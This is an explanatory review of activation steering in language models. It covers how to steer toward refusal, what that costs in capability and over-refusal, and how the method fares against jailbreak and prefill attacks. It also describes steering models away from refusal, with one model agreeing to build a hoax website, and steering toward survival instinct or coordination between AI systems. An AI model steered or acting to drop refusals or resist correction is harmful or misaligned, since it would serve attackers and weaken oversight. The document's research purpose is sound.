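# The trade-off between safety and fluent capability in activation steering of language models

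## How activation steering works and how its benefits and costs are measured

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while the model runs. A developer finds a direction in the model's activations, its internal numbers, that is associated with some behaviour, such as declining a request, and shifts the activations along it as the model writes. The weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, do not change. Researchers also call it activation engineering or representation engineering, and most current versions descend from work published in 2022 and 2023. A common safety use is to make a chat model refuse harmful requests more often. The usual worry is that steering also makes the model worse at everything else.

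### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers for one token after one layer. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, an older open model from Meta often used in this field, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore produces 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers.

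Each layer adds its output to what it received instead of replacing it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the result as a running sum, the "residual stream", which every layer reads from and writes to. Within a layer, a component called attention moves information between tokens, and a second component transforms each token's numbers separately. A small edit can have large effects because a vector that a developer adds after layer 13, for example, stays in the sum for all later layers, and attention can carry its influence to later tokens.

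### The steering equation

The basic edit is one line:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the steering vector, α is the steering strength and h′ is the activation the next layer receives. A negative α steers the model away from the behaviour.

The most common recipe for v is a difference in means. The developer runs the model on examples of the wanted behaviour and on examples of its opposite, averages the activations of each group at some layer, and subtracts:

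v = (mean activation on refusals) − (mean activation on compliant answers)

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that activations had three numbers instead of 4,096.

| Example | Activation |
|---|---|
| Request A, refused | (3, 1, 0) |
| Request B, refused | (5, 1, 4) |
| Request A, answered | (1, 2, 0) |
| Request B, answered | (1, 4, 4) |
| Mean of the refusals | (4, 1, 2) |
| Mean of the answers | (1, 3, 2) |
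| Steering vector v | (3, −2, 0) |

The third number might track the topic. It differs between the two requests but not between refusing and answering the same request, so it cancels out. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) relies on this cancellation. Its paired examples repeat the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end. The method averages over hundreds of pairs because a vector from a single pair is noisy.

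A new request has h = (2, 3, 6). At α = 1 the edit gives (5, 1, 6), whose first two numbers look like those of a refusal. At α = 3 it gives (11, −3, 6), which is unlike anything in the table. The same problem occurs in real models. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) consider it unsurprising that strong steering hurts performance, because it produces internal states that did not occur in training.

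The value of α is hard to interpret without knowing where the vector is added and how large the activations are there. Panickssery and colleagues add their vector at one layer, to every token after the user's prompt, while Stickland and colleagues add one at each of layers 2 to 22, to every token. Activations also differ in size between layers and between models. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore also reports a relative strength, which is the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of an activation at that layer. Few papers report this ratio. In the toy example, αv has length 3.6 at α = 1 and h has length 7, so the relative strength is about 0.5.

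Other ways to get a direction include taking the weights of a simple classifier and optimising v directly. Barez and colleagues warn against reading too much into a vector that works, however it was found. Its success shows only that the direction influences the behaviour. The direction may also encode other things, which steering would change too.

### Adding, setting and gating

Adding a fixed vector shifts every activation by the same amount, regardless of where it started. The model already refused request B in the table with its activation at (5, 1, 4), and steering with α = 1 would still move that activation to (8, −1, 4). The strength alone therefore does not determine how the steered model will behave, which *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) lists among the major limitations of this method.

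Setting a feature to a fixed value avoids that problem. It needs a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, almost all zeros, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. Each entry in the list is a feature, and some features are associated with a recognisable behaviour. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) hold a refusal-related feature at a chosen value, which they call clamping. If that value is 10, the feature rises by 10 on a token where it was 0 and by 1 on a token where it was 9.

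Clamping alone still applies the same refusal feature to a harmless question about cooking as to a request for malware. The usual solution is a gate, which in its simplest form multiplies the edit by 1 on some prompts and by 0 on the rest. A gate works with either an added vector or a clamped feature.

The gate can also use a direction in activation space to recognise the prompts that call for steering. Multiplying each number in an activation by the corresponding number in v and summing the products measures how far the activation lies along v. In the table, the refusals score 7 and 13 and the answers −1 and −5, so a cut-off of 3 separates them. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) build a separate "condition vector" from contrasting kinds of prompt, and add their refusal vector only when the current prompt's similarity to the condition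 vector passes a threshold. A developer can instead use an external classifier to decide when to steer, but this requires running a second model. Either kind of gate will sometimes be wrong. If it opens on a harmless prompt, the response suffers all the side effects of steering, and if it stays shut on a jailbreak (a prompt built to get around a model's safety training), steering provides no protection.

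### Why steer instead of retraining or prompting

The case against retraining mostly concerns models that have already been released. New jailbreaks keep appearing, but most users never send one. Stickland and colleagues argue that retraining the whole model to fix each new problem changes its behaviour in every user's workflow and risks breaking things that worked. Steering can change the model's response to one request in a batch without affecting the others, and it adds roughly one vector addition per steered layer.

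Steering also usually needs less data than conventional fine-tuning, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). Panickssery and colleagues report that making a vector takes under five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning the same model on 1,000 examples takes ten minutes on two. Making a vector is faster because it only requires running the model forwards. Both times are short at this scale, however, and the stability argument for steering seems stronger than the argument from computing time.

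A system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the conversation, requires even fewer resources. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that its strength can't be finely adjusted, so nobody can ask for 20% more caution and reliably get it. Models also tend to follow instructions less faithfully as a conversation grows, and some attacks persuade a model to ignore its instructions altogether. Still, prompting is a serious competitor to steering, and a steering result is hard to interpret without a comparison to it.

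Steering requires access to the model's activations, which customers of a closed model don't normally have. And because steering doesn't change the weights, anyone who has a copy of them can run the model without steering.

### Three kinds of cost

Over-refusal is the most visible drawback of steering. The steered model declines harmless requests, typically ones that share words or topics with harmful ones. Its knowledge may be intact, and it might answer the same question well with steering turned off.

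A model that has lost knowledge or reasoning ability attempts the question and gets it wrong, rather than refusing. A refusal on a maths test also counts as a wrong answer, so researchers have to check the answers for refusals to tell the two problems apart, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

Steering can also make a model's writing worse. A steered model that has the knowledge to answer a question and doesn't refuse may still repeat itself, ignore a requested format or lose track of the conversation after several turns.

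Papers often group some of these costs under a heading such as "utility" or "capability", which is unhelpful because the remedies differ. Better recognition of harmful prompts should reduce over-refusal. But it doesn't help when the gate correctly triggers steering, for example on the first message of a conversation, and the edit then stays on and garbles later replies about ordinary matters.

### What the tests measure and miss

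The basic measurements are the shares of unsafe and safe prompts that the model refuses. Many of the prompts come from two test sets. For one of them, *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) collected direct and disguised requests, both harmful and benign, across 13 categories of risk. Three people labelled each of the initial 1,725 prompt-and-response pairs. They agreed fairly well on whether a response was a refusal (0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but less well on whether a prompt or a response was harmful (0.55 and 0.50), so small differences between methods on this set deserve some suspicion.

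*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program), and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Without the unsafe prompts, a model that answers everything would get a perfect score. Each prompt is a single English sentence with no surrounding conversation, and Röttger and colleagues caution that the set can reveal a weakness but that success on it proves little.

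Refusals are hard to count because some responses refuse and then answer anyway. Simple keyword matching also wrongly classed a reply about disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because it opened with "I'm sorry to hear". A harm detector cannot replace a refusal detector, since Rao and colleagues observe that the helpful answer to the Python question and the needless refusal to answer it are both harmless text.

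**Attack success rate** is the share of attempts that get harmful output from the model, so lower is better. It depends on the attack, which may be a single disguised prompt or a conversation that escalates over several turns, and on the grader's threshold for success. Stickland and colleagues ask a language model to grade toxicity from one to four and count a three or four as a success; for another attack they use a scale from 0 to 1 with a cut-off at 0.5. Rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if the attacks and graders match. A low rate can also be misleading, because a broken model that produces gibberish gives attackers nothing useful.

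*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks et al., 2020) introduced MMLU, a test of knowledge with roughly 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school level to professional exams. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%, and a model that falls from 70% to 40% has lost two thirds of its margin over chance. GSM8K tests maths with school-level word problems that take several steps, and one mistake usually makes the final answer wrong. Researchers often score MMLU by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the answer letters, so a model can do well without writing a sentence. Scored this way, MMLU doesn't measure fluency or willingness to answer, both of which steering can affect.

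MT-Bench tests conversation, which multiple-choice benchmarks leave out. It has 80 multi-turn questions on subjects such as roleplay, maths and coding, and a language model grades the answers from 1 to 10. Stickland and colleagues liken a one-point drop to halving the computing power used for the model's initial training. Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, report that strong models agree with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agree with each other. This supports relying on average scores more than on any single score. Studies also use different judges. Stickland and colleagues used GPT-4, while *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing fine-tuning methods, uses the smaller GPT-4o-mini. MT-Bench conversations last only a few turns, which is too short to show the drift that sets in over a long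 conversation.

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces IFEval, which tests instruction following without a judge. Its roughly 500 prompts contain instructions that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words or using a keyword at least three times. The scoring is inexpensive and repeatable, but a false or pointless answer passes if it follows the checkable instructions. Most tests of this type also focus on English, according to *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026). Yang and colleagues run IFEval alongside a model judge that rates fluency and relevance to the question, which seems sensible because each catches failures the other misses.

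### The Pareto frontier

With a benefit on one side and several costs on the other, no single score can rank steering methods. The Pareto frontier is the standard way round this. One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The frontier is the set of settings that nothing dominates. Some invented figures show the idea:

| Setting | Unsafe prompts refused | MMLU score |
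|---|---|---|
| No steering | 60% | 68% |
| Weak steering | 80% | 66% |
| Medium steering, poorly chosen layer | 75% | 60% |
| Strong steering | 95% | 45% |

Weak steering is better than medium steering on both safety and capability, so there is no reason to use the medium setting. The other three settings are all on the frontier, and choosing among them requires judging how much capability to give up for a given gain in safety.

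Raj turns that judgement into an explicit budget. He sets a maximum loss of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, then picks the steering strength with the largest behavioural gain that keeps every protected benchmark within that limit. He estimates each loss pessimistically, using the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, then freezes the setting and tests it on fresh questions. With a 3-point budget, he would choose weak steering in the table above, if we ignore the confidence interval. Yang and colleagues instead vary the strength of each method and plot a curve, with the intended effect on one axis and the average of eleven side effects on the other. This average weights each side effect equally, so a developer who cares mostly about maths might rank the methods differently.

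A frontier reflects only the measures it plots. Strong steering in the table might refuse nine in ten safe prompts and still be on the frontier, because the table has no column for over-refusal. If a gate never opens on MMLU questions, the MMLU score stays the same however much the edit would harm the model's output. The damage then falls entirely on harmless prompts that the gate mistakes for harmful ones.

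## Raising the strength of a steering vector until capability falls

The simplest way to study the trade-off is to keep one steering vector and raise its strength until the model's other abilities suffer. Raj did this in November 2026 with four open chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5). He used contrastive activation addition, the difference-in-means method of Panickssery and colleagues, on seven behaviours. These were refusal, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user states), hallucination (making things up), corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, a preference for immediate reward, and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems.

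### Choosing a strength and freezing it

Each behaviour has a set of questions with two possible answers, only one of which shows the behaviour. The score is the average probability the model gives to that answer. Raj split the 458 refusal questions into 275 for building the vector, 92 for choosing the settings and 91 for the final test.

He chose the layer before the strength. After a quick pass over every layer, he searched the nine layers around the best one at strengths from −2 to 2, and kept the layer where steering moved the behaviour furthest in both directions combined. He considered capability only when he picked the strength, using the loss budget to limit losses on three benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (picking the most plausible continuation of a passage). If no strength qualified, he set it to zero, which left the model unsteered.

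The frozen setting passed if, on questions he had held back, the behaviour still moved the intended way, with a confidence interval that excluded zero, and all three benchmarks stayed within budget. He did not retry a setting that failed. Other researchers use similar rules with less data. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) looks for the strongest expression of a trait that keeps an average coherence score of at least 75, but its first search tries each combination of layer and strength on only five questions.

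Four models, seven behaviours and two directions (more or less of the behaviour) give 56 cases at each budget.

| Loss budget | Cases with a non-zero strength | Survived the fresh test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The average behavioural gain across the 109 distinct non-zero settings was almost the same on the test questions (12.4 percentage points) as on the questions used for selection (12.5). Nearly all the failures at the 1-point budget were due to lost capability, since 23 of the 24 settings still moved the behaviour but only 9 stayed within the limit.

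I̶t would be easy to read too much into that 37.5%.

A budget of 1 point is about the smallest the test can resolve. Suppose steering changes whether 4% of 1,500 answers are correct, half for the better and half for the worse. The true loss is zero, but the 95% interval for the change in accuracy extends to about 1 point below zero. Choosing the strongest setting that passes makes this worse, because a setting that barely passes on one set of questions will often barely fail on another. Raj accepts that low survival at this budget may partly reflect conservative intervals. The low survival figure is weak evidence that these models lose capability under slight steering, but it does show how hard it is to certify a 1-point limit with 1,500 questions per benchmark.

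The usable range also differed between models. In Mistral, 8 of 14 settings stayed within the 3-point budget, compared with 12 of 14 in Qwen2.5. MMLU usually reached the limit first in Llama 3.1, and HellaSwag often did in the other three models, so a developer who checked only one benchmark would have missed losses on the other. Averages also hide variation between prompts. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same steering method moves behaviour the wrong way on many inputs.

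### Ruling out a generic disturbance

Any large enough edit changes a model's output, so a shift in behaviour doesn't by itself show that the vector's direction matters. Raj therefore compared each frozen setting with three kinds of control vector, drawing 20 of each kind:

- Norm-matched vectors point in random directions and have the same length as the real vector.
- Label-shuffled vectors come from the same examples as the real one, but with the two answers swapped at random in about half the pairs, so that most of the contrast cancels.
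- Off-target-KL-matched vectors are random directions scaled by their effect on output. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Raj adjusted each vector until it disturbed the next-token probabilities on 48 unrelated prompts about as much as the real vector did.

All three kinds of control vector produced average gains of less than half a point, against 12.4 points for the real vectors. Out of 109 settings, the real vector beat the 97.5th percentile of its norm-matched controls in 105, its KL-matched controls in 92 and its label-shuffled controls in 79. The label-shuffled controls were probably the hardest to beat because, when the swaps are uneven by chance, the vector keeps some of the real contrast, in either its original or reversed direction. With only 20 controls per setting, these counts are descriptive and not formal significance tests.

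The most important result for the trade-off is the KL-matched one, which shows that a random vector can disturb unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector does without producing any of the behaviour. The disturbance therefore seems to be a side effect of steering rather than how it works, so better edits might keep the behavioural gain and disturb unrelated prompts less.

### Where the frozen settings failed

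Raj then ran the 3-point settings on tests he hadn't used to choose them. Accuracy on GSM8K, the school maths test, fell by 10.24 points on average, more than three times the budget. The evidence for individual settings is weaker, since he used only 64 questions and the confidence intervals supported a fall in just 14 of the 56 settings. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, went up by 6.63% on a sample of Wikipedia articles, and rose more in settings with higher relative strength (a rank correlation of 0.82).

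The test format is a likely reason for the gap. All three protected benchmarks are multiple choice, while GSM8K requires the model to write out several steps, with the vector added at each new token.

Raj found a different weakness in free-form writing. He collected answers to 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol graded how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 4, without being told which model or setting had produced it.

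| Behaviour | Steered away from it | Unsteered | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed in generated text as the multiple-choice results suggested it would. Steering towards refusal, as a safety developer would want, did not increase refusals in text, and steering away from hallucination slightly increased it. The sample is small and nobody checked the judge against human graders, so the small differences in the table may be noise. Even so, the lack of a visible gain in refusal is a problem for anyone who tunes a refusal vector on multiple-choice questions.

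Llama 3.1 was still generating text after 4,096 tokens on 7 of the 24 refusal prompts when steered away from refusal, and on 5 of the 24 hallucination prompts when steered towards hallucination. Raj left these prompts out of the grading, so the scores above don't include the most obviously broken output. A developer wouldn't steer in either direction for safety, but both settings had passed the benchmark limits when Raj selected them.

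### Why more strength brings more over-refusal

An invented example shows one reason why strength has a price. Before a model picks its next token, it gives every candidate a raw score, or logit, and the differences between logits determine the probabilities. Suppose that the model has only two options, refusing and answering. If refusal is x logits ahead, its probability is

P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

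Suppose refusal starts 2 logits behind on a harmful prompt and 6 behind on a benign one, and steering adds α to the refusal logit on every prompt.

| α | Harmful prompt refused | Benign prompt refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 88% | 12% |
| 6 | 98% | 50% |
| 8 | 99.8% | 88% |

Raising the steering strength from 0 to 4 is a good trade-off, since refusal of harmful requests rises by 76 points and over-refusal by only 12. From 4 to 8, over-refusal rises steeply, while refusal of harmful requests can barely increase because it is already near its maximum.

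The two prompts stay 4 logits apart at every strength. Adding the same α to every prompt changes where refusal begins, but it can't make the model better at telling the prompts apart. A gate can improve that separation if it applies a larger α to harmful prompts than to benign ones. The example models only over-refusal, not damage to reasoning, so a model that followed it exactly would be as good at maths at α = 8 as at α = 0 whenever it answered.

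### What the theory of steering strength predicts

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, extend this kind of calculation to a whole vocabulary, using a mathematical model much simpler than a real language model. Each token belongs to exactly one concept, and each context contains tokens from a single concept. A token is more likely after a context that shares its concept. The model has no layers, and each context has one activation, which training can set freely. They assume that training has reproduced the probabilities in the data perfectly.

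Under these assumptions, steering with a difference-in-means vector multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

p_α(z) ∝ p(z) · e^(αM(z))

M(z) measures how strongly the steering examples favour token z. It is the token's average log-probability after the positive examples minus its average after the negative ones. In a small invented vocabulary, for example, M might be 2 for "sorry", 1 for "cannot" and −1 for "sure".

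| α | "sorry" | "cannot" | "sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 1 | 11% | 38% | 51% |
| 2 | 41% | 50% | 9% |
| 4 | 86% | 14% | under 0.1% |

The probability of "cannot" rises and then falls, even though the word belongs to the target concept. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that nearly every token follows this pattern, and that tokens outside the target concept peak at a lower strength than tokens inside it. The exceptions are the tokens with the highest M, whose probability keeps rising, and those with the lowest M, whose probability keeps falling. In a middle range of strengths, therefore, the target concept is likely and the model still has several words to choose from. Beyond that range, the probability concentrates on a few tokens, which would make repetitive text likely.

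The probability of the target concept as a whole rises with steering strength along an S-shaped curve, without peaking and then falling.

Their third result concerns cross-entropy, the average penalty a model pays for giving low probability to the token that actually comes next. Perplexity is the same quantity on an exponential scale. Near α = 0, the increase is approximately

ΔCE ≈ ½ α² · (average variance of M)

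For small α, cross-entropy rises with the square of the strength, so doubling α roughly quadruples the increase, and a very light push has almost no effect. There is no linear term because the derivation assumes a perfectly trained model, which no change in either direction can improve. The increase also depends on the variance, which is large when the vector favours some plausible next tokens much more than others and zero when it favours them all equally. Cross-entropy can't distinguish a model that has lost knowledge of a subject from one that merely prefers different words, since it rises in both cases.

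Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that real transformers steered at extreme strengths give the same next-token probabilities whatever the prompt. These models rescale the final activation to a standard size before turning it into logits, so once αv is much larger than everything else in the sum, the rescaled activation depends on v alone. The cross-entropy then levels off because the prompt no longer affects the predictions.

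They checked these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network to Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, using twelve concepts such as joy, evil and medicine. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy was U-shaped around zero steering strength in every model and flattened at large strengths. MMLU scores fell as they strengthened an "evil" vector. The S-shaped curve for concepts was less reliable, especially in early layers, and some exceptions arose because the judge model classified words like "cold" and "sad" as evil. The twelve concepts did not include refusal, but two of the cases below test it directly with strength sweeps on Llama 2 Chat and Phi-3 Mini.

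Their advice, which is close to Raj's method, is to find the strength at which output visibly degenerates, then search below it for the strongest effect with an acceptable loss of quality. They also suggest adjusting α to the prompt, because the peaks fall at different strengths for different prompts.

### Activations the later layers can't use

The simplified model has no later layers, so it leaves out the damage that Stickland and colleagues expect from activations unlike any in training. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) build their account in *Why Steering Works* on this idea. They assume that normal activations lie on or near a limited region of activation space, and that the rest of the network processes an activation less reliably the further it is from that region.

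To test this, they take a question with two sensible answers, one showing a trait and the other its opposite. "Preference" compares the probabilities of the two answers. "Utility" compares their combined probability with that of everything else the model might write, including nonsense. In Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion), preference rose in a straight line at low strengths and then flattened, while utility was highest near zero and declined on both sides. The logit example above assumes that the straight line continues at high strengths, so it probably overstates what very strong steering can achieve.

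Curves derived from the distance idea fit the measurements closely, mostly with R² above 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. This supports the idea less than it seems to, because the curves have several adjustable parameters and other explanations could produce the same shape. Xu and colleagues also say that safety-critical content remains largely untested. Their most useful finding may be that scaling up weight changes from fine-tuning in the same way gave similar curves, which suggests that the trade-off isn't specific to activation steering.

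The choice of vector matters as well as its strength. A difference-in-means vector in Gemma 2 scored 1.06 on a 0–2 scale combining concept, instruction following and fluency, while a vector that Xu and colleagues trained to protect utility scored 1.65. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that steering moves an activation from one stable region to another, and sets the strength separately for each activation.

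### Direction and length

Adding a vector changes both the activation's direction and its length. In the earlier toy example, h = (2, 3, 6) has length 7 and an alignment of 0 with v = (3, −2, 0), where alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and runs from −1 to 1. At α = 1, the alignment rises to 0.46 and the length to 7.9. At α = 3, the alignment is 0.84 and the length is 12.9. These two changes could have different effects, but α controls both.

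*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) separates the direction of activations from their length in seven models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, using data on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. These concepts lie in the direction, since simple classifiers recognised them almost equally well after the researchers scaled every activation to the same length. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, accuracy on truthfulness was 81.6% with the original activations, 81.1% with equal lengths, and 53.8%, close to guessing, with the length alone.

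The length of the activations still affected the quality of the text. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated each activation to a chosen alignment with the concept, then either kept its original length or increased it by 20%. In the table, perplexity is a multiple of the unsteered model's, and the gain is in percentage points on the task the steering targets.

| Alignment | Perplexity, same length | Perplexity, 20% longer | Gain, same length | Gain, 20% longer |
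|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.59 | 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.03 | 6.02 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.72 | 7.33 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.45 | 4.83 |

At an alignment of 0.7, the extra length cuts perplexity by a factor of 1.8. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a strongly steered activation of fixed length has less room for other information. But perplexity is still 83 times normal, which makes the model useless, so nobody should steer this strongly. The rows for lower alignments are more relevant to a developer. Most of the gain is already present at 0.3, and raising the alignment to 0.5 adds about one more point while increasing perplexity several times over.

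In another experiment, they held the activation's length and its alignment with the concept fixed and rotated only the remaining part by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. Perplexity rose by a little over 20% and MMLU accuracy fell by more than a point. Since the concept's part of the activation had not changed, the loss must have come from disturbing the other information in the activation.

### Rotating within a plane

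If so, an edit that leaves the other information alone should cost less. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, confine the edit to a two-dimensional plane. One axis is the refusal direction, and the other captures how that direction varies from layer to layer. They rotate the part of the activation that lies in this plane to a chosen angle θ and leave the rest as it was:

h′ = h − p + |p| (cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

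Here p is the part of h in the plane, |p| is its length, and b₁ and b₂ are the two axes. The edit is at most 2|p| long at any angle, whereas an edit made by addition grows without limit as α rises. Rotation also produces weaker alignment than the strong alignments in the table above, because it redirects only the part of the activation already in the plane.

Vu and Nguyen tried 36 steering angles around the full circle on models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 7B refused to create a hoax website at 20 degrees and agreed at 200. Scores on six short benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, stayed close to the unsteered level at nearly every angle. The clear exception was the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which lost accuracy between 160 and 280 degrees.

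These scores come from an adaptive version of the method, which rotates an activation only if it already points towards refusal. Activations from harmless prompts tend to point the other way, so the method probably left many activations on the benchmark questions unedited, and the scores may reflect this condition as much as the rotation. Without the condition, the models of 7 billion parameters and above still wrote coherently at every angle, which is better evidence for rotation itself, but the 3-billion-parameter models often produced incoherent text. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, too few to rule out a loss of a point or two. The refusal tests used only harmful prompts, 104 in total, so they couldn't measure over-refusal.

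## Llama 2 Chat: a harmlessness vector and a model trained to tolerate it

Raj's settings kept losses within the limit on multiple-choice tests, but the models lost more when they had to write out their answers. Stickland and colleagues had measured the loss in conversation more than two years earlier, in June 2024, on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. Although the model is now old, the experiment is still useful because it compares the safety gain with the loss in answer quality at several steering strengths. It also tests a remedy, retraining the model so that steering disturbs it less. Llama 2 Chat had already undergone extensive safety training, so steering had to improve on a fairly robust model.

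### The vector and the two attack tests

The harmlessness vector is the difference in mean activations between paired answers to harmful requests. If the request is for help hotwiring a car, for example, one answer declines and the other starts to explain. Steering here covers layers 2 to 22, while Raj steered a single layer, so the steering strengths can't be compared.

The published strengths are negative, even though the paper defines the vector as good answers minus bad ones, which should make positive strengths the safe direction. The results only make sense with the sign reversed, so −0.75 is a stronger push towards harmlessness than −0.25.

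Stickland and colleagues built the first attack test themselves. They had language models write 20 to 40 requests in each of 14 categories, ranging from crime and racial bias to whether the model claims to have feelings or internet access. They also applied ten known jailbreak formats to the requests in three categories. They told GPT-3.5 to grade the answers by the standards of a family-friendly company and to count nonsense as harmless.

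The second test is a prefill attack, in which the attacker supplies the opening of the model's own answer. It succeeds 92% of the time against the unsteered model, compared with 20.3% for the first test. The test uses only 50 requests, so each one accounts for 2 percentage points of the success rate.

### What the strength sweep cost

| Strength | Manual jailbreaks succeeding | Prefill attacks succeeding | MT-Bench |
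|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| −0.25 | 19.5% | 88% | 6.24 |
| −0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| −0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |

Going from 0 to −0.5 lowers the MT-Bench score by about half a point, and going from −0.5 to −0.75 lowers it by another 1.38. That last step also provides most of the protection against prefill attacks, reducing successful attacks from 43 to 37 out of 50.

The gains at the milder settings are hard to distinguish from noise. If the categories averaged 30 requests, the first test had about 1,300 prompts, so each rate has a 95% margin of error of roughly 2 points. The falls to 19.5% and 19.3% are well inside that margin. The small MT-Bench losses at the same settings could also be partly noise, although they grow with every step.

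Stickland and colleagues roughly equate a one-point drop on MT-Bench with halving the training compute. The strongest setting lowers the score by nearly two points, equivalent to nearly two halvings. They don't say how much of that loss came from refusing harmless questions and how much from poor writing.

*A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites this result and argues that many steering papers either don't measure the damage to capability or measure it in ways that understate it. The size of the loss depends on the model and the method. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports MT-Bench scores close to the unsteered level for one method on the much larger Llama 3.3.

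### Cautious prompts and fine-tuning as rivals

Stickland and colleagues compared steering to two cautionary system prompts. One states that the next instruction seems suspicious, and the other states that the user has been flagged as suspicious.

They also fine-tuned the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer more likely. To reduce the computation, they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that are added to them. The rank of these matrices sets their size, and a rank-1 version has almost as few parameters as a steering vector.

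| Method | Manual jailbreaks succeeding | Prefill attacks succeeding | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: suspicious instruction | 11.6% | 90% | 3.54 |
| Prompt: suspicious user | 15.2% | 88% | 4.44 |
| DPO, rank 128 | 14.3% | 78% | 6.43 |
| DPO, rank 128, steered at −0.125 | 13.4% | 80% | 6.17 |
| DPO, rank 1 | 12.9% | 76% | 6.20 |
| DPO, rank 1, steered at −0.125 | 7.7% | 72% | 6.01 |

The prompts stopped more manual jailbreaks than steering did, but they barely affected the prefill attack and made the model a much worse assistant. The outputs showed that it was refusing too many benign requests, probably because every conversation opened with a warning about the user or the request. Both prompts were blunt, though, so these results are little evidence of how well a careful prompt would work. In the later comparison by Yang and colleagues, no steering method beat a tailored prompt on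 the overall balance of effect and side effects.

DPO is the stronger alternative to steering. At rank 128, it beats steering at −0.25 and −0.5 on all three measures. Steering at −0.75 does better only on the prefill attack, stopping two more attacks out of 50, but its MT-Bench score is 1.76 points lower.

Half of the DPO training pairs were the same kind of data that produced the steering vector, so DPO's advantage probably comes from how it uses them. The other half were ordinary chat requests, with GPT-4's answers preferred over Llama 2's own. These pairs show the model what to preserve, and the difference-in-means method used to compute the steering vector has no equivalent. They may also have slightly inflated the DPO models' MT-Bench scores, since GPT-4 was the judge. Training used 768 examples and took about 50 minutes on one GPU.

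The paper gives too little attention to the last row of the table, where a rank-1 fine-tune with very light steering let through 7.7% of manual jailbreaks, the lowest rate of any setting tested, and scored 6.01 on MT-Bench. Steering alone at −0.5 scored almost the same on MT-Bench but let through 19.3%.

### KL-then-steer, step by step

If steering hurts because the model never met such activations in training, one answer is to let it meet them. Stickland and colleagues call their version KL-then-steer. Each training step goes as follows:

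1. Pick a concept that made the model misbehave in early tests, such as crime or anger. Build a vector from 5 to 10 sentence pairs, each setting a sentence about that concept against one about something harmless, such as tennis.
2. Draw a steering strength at random between −c and c, where c is a chosen maximum. The model therefore practises being pushed both ways.
3. Take a batch of ordinary requests from UltraChat, a large collection of chat conversations, and run the model being trained with the vector added.
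4. Run the original model on the same text without steering.
5. Adjust the trainable weights, a rank-128 LoRA, to bring the steered model's next-token probabilities closer to the original's.

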